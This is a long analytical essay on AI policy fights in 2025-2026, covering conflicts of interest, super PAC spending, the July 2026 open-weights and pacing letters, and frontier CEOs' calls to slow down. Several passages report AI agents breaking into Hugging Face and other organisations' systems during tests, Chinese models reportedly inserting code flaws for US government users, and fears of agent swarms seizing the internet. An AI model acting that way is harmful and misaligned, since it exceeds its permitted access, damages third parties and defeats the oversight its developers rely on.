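Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept his ties to it while he advised the president. American law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but public documents showed that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public.

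The *New York Times* investigated these holdings in late 2025 and concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025). The newspaper counted 708 technology investments, including 449 in AI companies that his policies could help. It also found that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining holdings or the dates of his sales, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance.

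Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth", and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. A memo from that office supports part of his account. Fortune (2025) reported that it showed he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. But a seller receives the market price, so Sacks gave up only any later gain. Nobody can compare that with what he stood to earn from the investments he kept without knowing what those investments are worth.

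Sacks's policy fit his interests. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Most start-ups are too small for SB 53's main duties to apply to them, so overturning that law would have done little for a typical company in his portfolio, though other state laws could affect such companies more. So he had a conflict of interest, but its size is unknown, and it has no bearing on whether Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. Steve Bannon, who lobbied against Sacks's policies, told NPR that the conflicts worried him less than Sacks's judgement.

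### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also suspected a hidden interest behind its critics, and it used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to look for one. According to Zeff's article on AI safety advocates, in 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, and six other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Encode's messages about SB 53.

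Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had publicly opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had advised on SB 1047, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena at home as he sat down to dinner. He said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also denied receiving money from Musk and said he would have told OpenAI so if it had just asked. He said the subpoena in effect demanded a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

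OpenAI had some grounds for asking about money. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and a court may reasonably want to know who pays for a group that intervenes in a case. But OpenAI also asked for messages to legislators about a California bill, which would reveal little about funding. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the demands does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but answering them is expensive for a small group either way. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. That risk makes his objection better evidence than a competitor's would have been.

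### Two networks and their donors

In American elections, a super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it acts independently of them. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, passes much of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its rival, Public First, has a similar pair: Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans.

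Leading the Future received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million of this. OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, though OpenAI insists that it is independent of the group (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the group, said it supports politicians who want "a smart national regulatory framework" (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money* (Common Dreams).

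Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the rival network. The shared aims listed in its February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) included transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and no federal override of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The company denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of developers like itself.

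In July Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. It had not mentioned this condition in February, when Bloomberg ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Such a condition limits less than it appears to, because a group that had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on public education could use a gift reserved for education instead and spend the $10 million on campaigning. Amodei himself also gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

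| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($100 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Stated aim | A single national approach, with lighter rules | Stricter safeguards, with state laws left in place unless Congress does more |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
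| Spending on the Bores race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |

The public can see only part of the election money. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and by the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog group claims this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

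Other groups planned to spend heavily too. Meta announced it would spend $65 million on state elections. Sacks backed Innovation Council Action, which intended to spend at least $100 million on candidates who would support Trump's plan to move AI regulation to the federal level, according to Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers Are Pouring Huge Sums of Money Into the Midterm Elections*.

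Anthropic's donations are weak evidence about its sincerity. A company would pay for a campaign whether it wanted to prevent a catastrophe or capture its regulators. The $40 million was also less than 1% of the annual revenue Amodei had reported the previous October. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen Horowitz, which might be protecting its investments or acting on the beliefs about progress that its co-founder published years earlier.

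### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote the state's AI safety law and then ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Money alone does not explain Bores's defeat, which looked like a triumph for Leading the Future. The group's opponents had spent nearly twice as much on him as it had spent against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The attack also hurt the people behind it. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the spending. Many OpenAI employees also objected, and Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future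 another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one such advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise ran two advertisements in Texas that did not mention AI, promoting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz to one audience and the Democrat Colin Allred to another.

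Leading the Future had planned this from the start. It copied the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 campaigned on whatever mattered to voters and avoided mentioning cryptocurrency. Sledge describes the method as building a huge fund, then using it to punish politicians who favour unwelcome rules and to help those who might be friendly. The money is meant to influence politicians, who know where it comes from, so voters do not need to know what the donors want. Public First's use of the same method is harder to defend because the group campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

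### The November results

Both networks claimed success on 3 November. About 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's, but Leading the Future mostly backed people in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future, or a new committee close to it, spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

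Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. However, Democrats did well almost everywhere, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that many of them had campaigned against technology companies and data centres. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates who favoured regulation may therefore not have needed Public First's money.

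Support from Leading the Future did not guarantee agreement with it, either. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". But the group can succeed without persuading most politicians, because it mainly needs to stop bills. Hunt noted after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators are enough to block it.

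## The two open letters of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, technology companies asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. On 28 July, employees of frontier developers asked them for tools to slow AI development. OpenAI endorsed both requests. Anthropic endorsed only the second, and critics accused it of protecting its business.

### The events behind the letters

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the company switched both models off worldwide because it could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials apparently believed someone had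 found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access on 1 July.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company published the weights on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

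Moonshot had a commercial reason to give the model away. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company with few chips reach customers through other companies' machines. Moonshot can still earn money from the largest of those companies, because its licence requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement. Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open in October.

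The launch revived an argument inside the Trump administration. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked that plan and several others, but some of those officials had since left.

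Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which is consistent with distillation but could also result from Claude-written text in its training data. By 24 July the White House was defending open models in general while threatening sanctions against companies that covertly distilled American models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

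On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own systems.

### The case for open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* begins with access, arguing that a business can pay for a frontier model when a problem needs one and run a cheaper, specialised model for everything else. The signers expect this choice to matter more as people use AI for billions of everyday tasks. They argue that competition extends beyond the companies that train models, because cloud providers, chipmakers and application developers can all compete to serve a model that nobody controls. They also want customers who change suppliers to keep what they have built with AI.

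These three arguments are mainly economic, and they are strong for any model that could not do serious harm. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid would also be cheap and adaptable, so the case for openness there depends on the signers' fourth argument, which is about security. They argue that openness helps defenders and exposes flaws, and that relying on a few closed models means a failure in one could affect everyone.

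The signers admit that publication is irreversible and that modified versions are hard to trace. They conclude that prohibition is the wrong response, but a government could instead require tests before release. They do not explain when a restriction would stop being "premature".

The signers ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets, tools and tests, and no premature limits on open models. Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed could profit from the first request by supplying the computing power.

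The signers also defend distillation as a normal way to improve and test models, and distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Both use the same technique, so the difference depends on whether the original model's developer has given permission and what the law forbids. The signers want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, but do not say whether breaking only a developer's terms of service is unlawful, which is the most common dispute. This vagueness made the letter easier to sign for OpenAI, which had warned officials about distillation, and for companies that build on other developers' models.

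Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. In an interview with the Council's president, Froman, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he argued for banning Chinese models from American businesses, whether open or closed. He cited evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert flaws into code when their users appear to be US government employees. He added that nobody can rule this out by looking at the weights. This weakens the signers' claim that openness allows outsiders to check a model.

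The signers still had reason to worry about a ban on Chinese models, because the American alternatives were limited. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for dangerous capabilities, wherever they come from, and letting those that pass enter the market.

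Support for the letter grew quickly. It had 25 signatories on the first day, a Friday, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. The signatories included the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz, but also companies such as DoorDash and Comcast, which are mainly users of AI.

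### Anthropic's reply

Amodei published Anthropic's answer on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so he thought it did not matter whether Chinese companies published theirs. He also feared that attackers would misuse open models, but he thought an American ban would not stop them, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

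He made three requests:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The first two requests are connected. China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei expected export controls to limit the models it can train. Distillation partly defeats those controls because it takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. The tests are meant to deal with misuse, and he acknowledged that they would work only if China took part. He thought China might, because biological weapons threaten it too.

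Mandatory tests could still prevent the release of the strongest open models. Testers would have to judge an open model by what it can do once users remove its refusals. A closed model with the same dangerous skill might pass, because its developer can keep the safeguards in place. If no open model above a certain skill level could pass, the testing requirement would ban those models without banning open weights as a category. Amodei wants tests to determine whether developers can reduce the risk, and he cites research on modular training that may make open models safer.

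The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had argued that suspending Fable was pointless because other models could do the same things, and the open-weights signers could make a similar argument about Kimi K3. But Anthropic had asked to keep selling a model it controlled, which is different from publishing one. In its June statement it also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Its positions in June and July are therefore consistent, although both suit a company that sells access to closed models.

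### Whether openness helps defenders more

Amodei agreed with much of what the signers wrote about access, competition and control. He rejected their claim about security, and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones matters here, because defenders can use it to prepare.

Several groups have estimated the lag by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open models do now. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI has measured both general ability and hacking skill, and published its most recent figure in *Open-weight models*.

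| Source | Period | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| British and American evaluators, as McGuire summarised them | July 2026 | Hacking, for Kimi K3 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

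Open models seem to have moved closer to closed models since 2025, but the 2026 figures do not show whether they are still catching up, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. The estimates also compare only released models. A developer's unreleased models may be further ahead, but they help only defenders who are allowed to use them.

Suppose a closed model learns to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and an open model does in July. Software companies with access to the closed model have six months to find these flaws in their own products. A flaw they repair within two months is gone before anyone can use the open model to find it. But if a hospital needs a year to replace a vulnerable system, that system is exposed for the last six months. The risk of hacking therefore depends heavily on both the length of the lag and the speed of repairs.

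The length of the lag matters much less for the attack Amodei fears, one with a weaponised virus, because a defence would take years even in the best case. If the defence takes two years, a six-month lag leaves people exposed for eighteen months, and doubling the lag still leaves them exposed for a year. AI could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. His conclusion depends on models becoming able to help with such an attack, and on attackers being able to get the materials.

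The lag also weakens the signers' claim that defenders need open models to keep up. An attacker with only open models is about half a year behind a defender with the best closed model. But defenders cannot always use closed models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of July's attack, the security rules of commercial closed models blocked the work, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Hugging Face turned to open models instead, and The Next Web reports that the company used one of them, GLM-5.2, to review more than 17,000 actions.

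The Fable suspension caused a similar problem. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives approved organisations early access to its hacking models to fix flaws, but organisations without approval when an attack begins get no help from it. These cases support the signers' argument that defenders need tools that no company or government can withdraw. They do not show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, because attackers rarely publish which tools helped them. AISI warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

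On present evidence, Amodei's argument is stronger for biology than for hacking. His remedy would settle only part of the dispute, because testing a model before release can show whether it is able to do harm, but not whether defenders will fix security flaws faster than attackers find them. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, they will match the closed models released in July 2026 by about January or February 2027.

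### The request for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* warned mainly about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems design better successors, which then design better ones, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. The letter said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating this research, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing such development.

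The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, nor did they specify the tools, the level of danger that would justify using them, or who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

This limited request attracted people who had not supported the 2023 pause letter. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August. According to Andrew Trask's figures, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.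 These percentages are rough because Trask took the employee numbers from LinkedIn. Few signers, if any, came from Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios, so it was more than a protest by employees against their employers. Signing committed the companies to nothing and required little sacrifice, so their endorsements are weak evidence of sincerity. They were less willing in 2023, when they were asked to stop at once, so the change may reflect the easier demand as much as greater concern.

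The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, but could not promise that China would join. McGuire thinks the United States should first widen its lead by denying China chips, since rules that slow American companies are politically difficult while China is close behind. A wider lead would give the United States more time, but China would have less reason to trust an agreement with a country trying to hold it back.

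Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop", much as Meredith Whittaker had said of the appeals of 2023. The signers had already cited competition as the reason they couldn't. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, added that competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. That is a reason to involve the government even if every company is willing.

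Nate Soares complained that the statement was too soft. He compared it to engineers praising a new bridge's benefits while experts disagreed about how likely the bridge was to collapse. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed that the statement understated the danger but thought the vagueness was deliberate and helped attract important signers. As in 2023, the number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of what the signers believe. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop.

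Some critics dismissed the statement as an attempt to keep out competitors or to advertise powerful products. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. Because he knows some of the signers, his reply is useful evidence about their motives, but not about the companies' endorsements. He also suspected that the critics were partly afraid to believe things were so serious. That is also a claim about motive, and it does not answer their argument.

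### How a company could support both letters

OpenAI could endorse both letters without contradiction, because access to AI and the pace of its development are separate questions. A government could, for example, limit the computing power that companies devote to automated AI research while leaving them free to publish the models they already have.

The two aims would conflict more as open models approached the frontier. If the leading companies stopped improving their models for a year while open models were four months behind and kept improving at the usual rate, developers of open models would catch up after four months and lead for the remaining eight. They might slow down sooner if they depended on distilling the leaders' models, but an agreement would still have to include them. It might also have to cover anyone with enough chips to train published weights further. A company that supports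 both letters will eventually have to explain how a slowdown would apply to open models. OpenAI said it hoped to work on pacing with the open-source community, but did not explain how.

Meta signed the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing statement. According to The Next Web, Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival laboratories the same day for talking mostly of "doom". He made his longer case for wide distribution two weeks later. Zhao's signature did not commit Meta, so this was a disagreement between him and Zuckerberg rather than a contradiction in company policy.

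### What the companies stood to gain

The most common accusation about the open-weights letter was that each company's business determined its position. The table compares the interests of six signatories and Anthropic.

| Company | Open-weights letter | What it mainly sells | What it gains or loses from cheap models | What it keeps closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed at launch | Chips | Gains customers who need chips to run the models | Its chip designs |
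| Microsoft | Signed at launch | Software and cloud computing | Gains cheaper AI for its products and more cloud customers, though it also has a stake in OpenAI | Much of its software, including Windows |
| Meta | Signed at launch | Advertising | Saves on the AI it uses to run its services | Its newest models |
| Replit | Signed by the first weekend | A service for building software with AI | Pays less for the models it relies on | It makes no models of its own |
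| Google | Signed over the first weekend | Advertising, cloud computing and AI services | Gains cloud customers but may lose sales of its Gemini models | Its strongest Gemini models |
| OpenAI | Signed over the first weekend | Subscriptions and access to its models | Mostly loses, because customers have cheaper alternatives | Its strongest GPT models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Access to its Claude models | Mostly loses, for the same reason | All its Claude models |

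The positions of Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Replit fit their commercial interests well. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could put pressure on prices and that everyone in the industry would welcome this. Catasta was frank about Replit's interest as a company that pays for models, but companies that sell them might not agree.

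The same explanation fits OpenAI less well, because it sells closed models as Anthropic does but still signed. Days earlier, Axios had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, though the published evidence about OpenAI was milder than the headline suggested. A spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models. OpenAI had also warned against distillation. These warnings are compatible with its signature, since a company can believe that a product is risky and still oppose a premature ban on it.

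OpenAI signed the letter, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. By signing, OpenAI avoided the criticism that Anthropic received, and it gave up nothing because the letter did not require anyone to publish a model. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Nolan reports that the officials forced it to delay the full release.

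Anthropic had suffered more from such intervention than OpenAI and still did not sign. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said this was because open models threatened its business. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the company would not stop "until they kneecap open source". Anthropic did have reasons to want less competition, because it was preparing for a stock-market listing and officials believed Moonshot had copied its model. The accusers had interests too. Sacks's firm had invested in many AI companies, and Kai-Fu Lee, who also pointed out Anthropic's absence, had founded a Chinese company that builds open models.

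OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed the letter and avoided criticism without changing their businesses. Anthropic could have done the same, so its refusal is modest evidence that it disagreed with the letter's claims about security. It may also have wanted to remain free to lobby for restrictions later. Anthropic supports strict testing for itself as well as its rivals. Weeks earlier, it had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests of frontier models every six months and penalize companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

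The most serious allegation came from an unnamed source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to officials every three to five months. The source did not identify the companies. If Anthropic was one of them, Amodei's statement that it had never advocated such a ban was false. Records of the meetings could settle the question, but neither the companies nor the government had published any.

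## The calls by AI company heads to slow down, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on all frontier developers, including Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours the heads of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. Unlike the employees who asked in July for tools to slow AI development, these men had the authority to slow their companies. Critics asked whether they would do it, and who would profit if they did.

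Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He argued that a more capable swarm of agents with equally bad aims could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

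The Italian newspaper Il Foglio, in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), objected that he did not explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' usual safeguards for the test. Both objections are fair, but his proposal does not depend on the exact forecast. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during testing. These cases suggest the problem extends beyond OpenAI, though they do not show how quickly it is getting worse.

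Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes agreement difficult.
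3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought the best way to slow the industry was to regulate every American frontier company, since regulation would also bind those that refused to cooperate, but he expected legislation to be slow. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his suggestion that companies set voluntary standards in the meantime.

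He also accepted that China limits how far democracies can slow down. If American companies are nine months ahead and a slowdown delays them by a year, they end up three months behind. He therefore repeated his July call for controls on chip exports, which would lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety.

### The replies

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although xAI had stayed out of earlier appeals to slow down. Sam Altman agreed ninety minutes later. That evening, Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. These replies promised much less than the headlines implied. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Of the three, only Altman promised a specific action, which was to admit embedded evaluators.

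Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money from the public, but it could still raise money from private investors.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests another motive, which could apply to all four companies. Elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. A company that expected regulation might prefer a mild slowdown that it had helped design. This would be self-interested, but it differs from wanting to shut out competitors.

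Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had postponed one of its models. His example shows that a company can slow down without an agreement, but it doesn't address companies that choose not to slow down.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports that Altman answered by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump was more willing to accept oversight, as long as it was voluntary. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI, but Amodei later welcomed it because it recommended steps similar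 to the first one he had proposed.

### Why critics distrusted the proposal

David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Amodei had given this view some support by writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no company would have to fall behind its rivals, which any way out of the prisoner's dilemma must ensure. But customers and smaller competitors might reasonably ask why the leaders should keep their advantage.

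Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker objected to the proposals because he did not want a few people to control intelligence.

On the night of 12 September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season manipulation. This test of their motives is imperfect, because a sincere company might refuse to slow down alone if it thought a more reckless rival would take the lead. But it relies on the companies' conduct, which outsiders can check more easily than their beliefs.

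Others, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the companies supervise themselves. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and thought regulation could change companies' incentives. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

Much of the argument about supervision concerned METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. Amodei had named it as a possible embedded evaluator. Olson reports that sceptics listed many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and thought competitors would never accept it because of them. Many safety organisations also employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic or receive free use of their models.

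The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that part of METR's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Even if the claim about funding is right, the tie is indirect, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is a more direct conflict of interest, because an evaluator that finds too many problems could lose the contract. Investors face the same problem, because companies pay the accountants who check their books. Governments address it by licensing auditors and punishing those who hide problems.

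In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The estimate supported Amodei's warning, but it was also good news for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares, so it is a poor test of whether METR would publish a finding that hurt the company.

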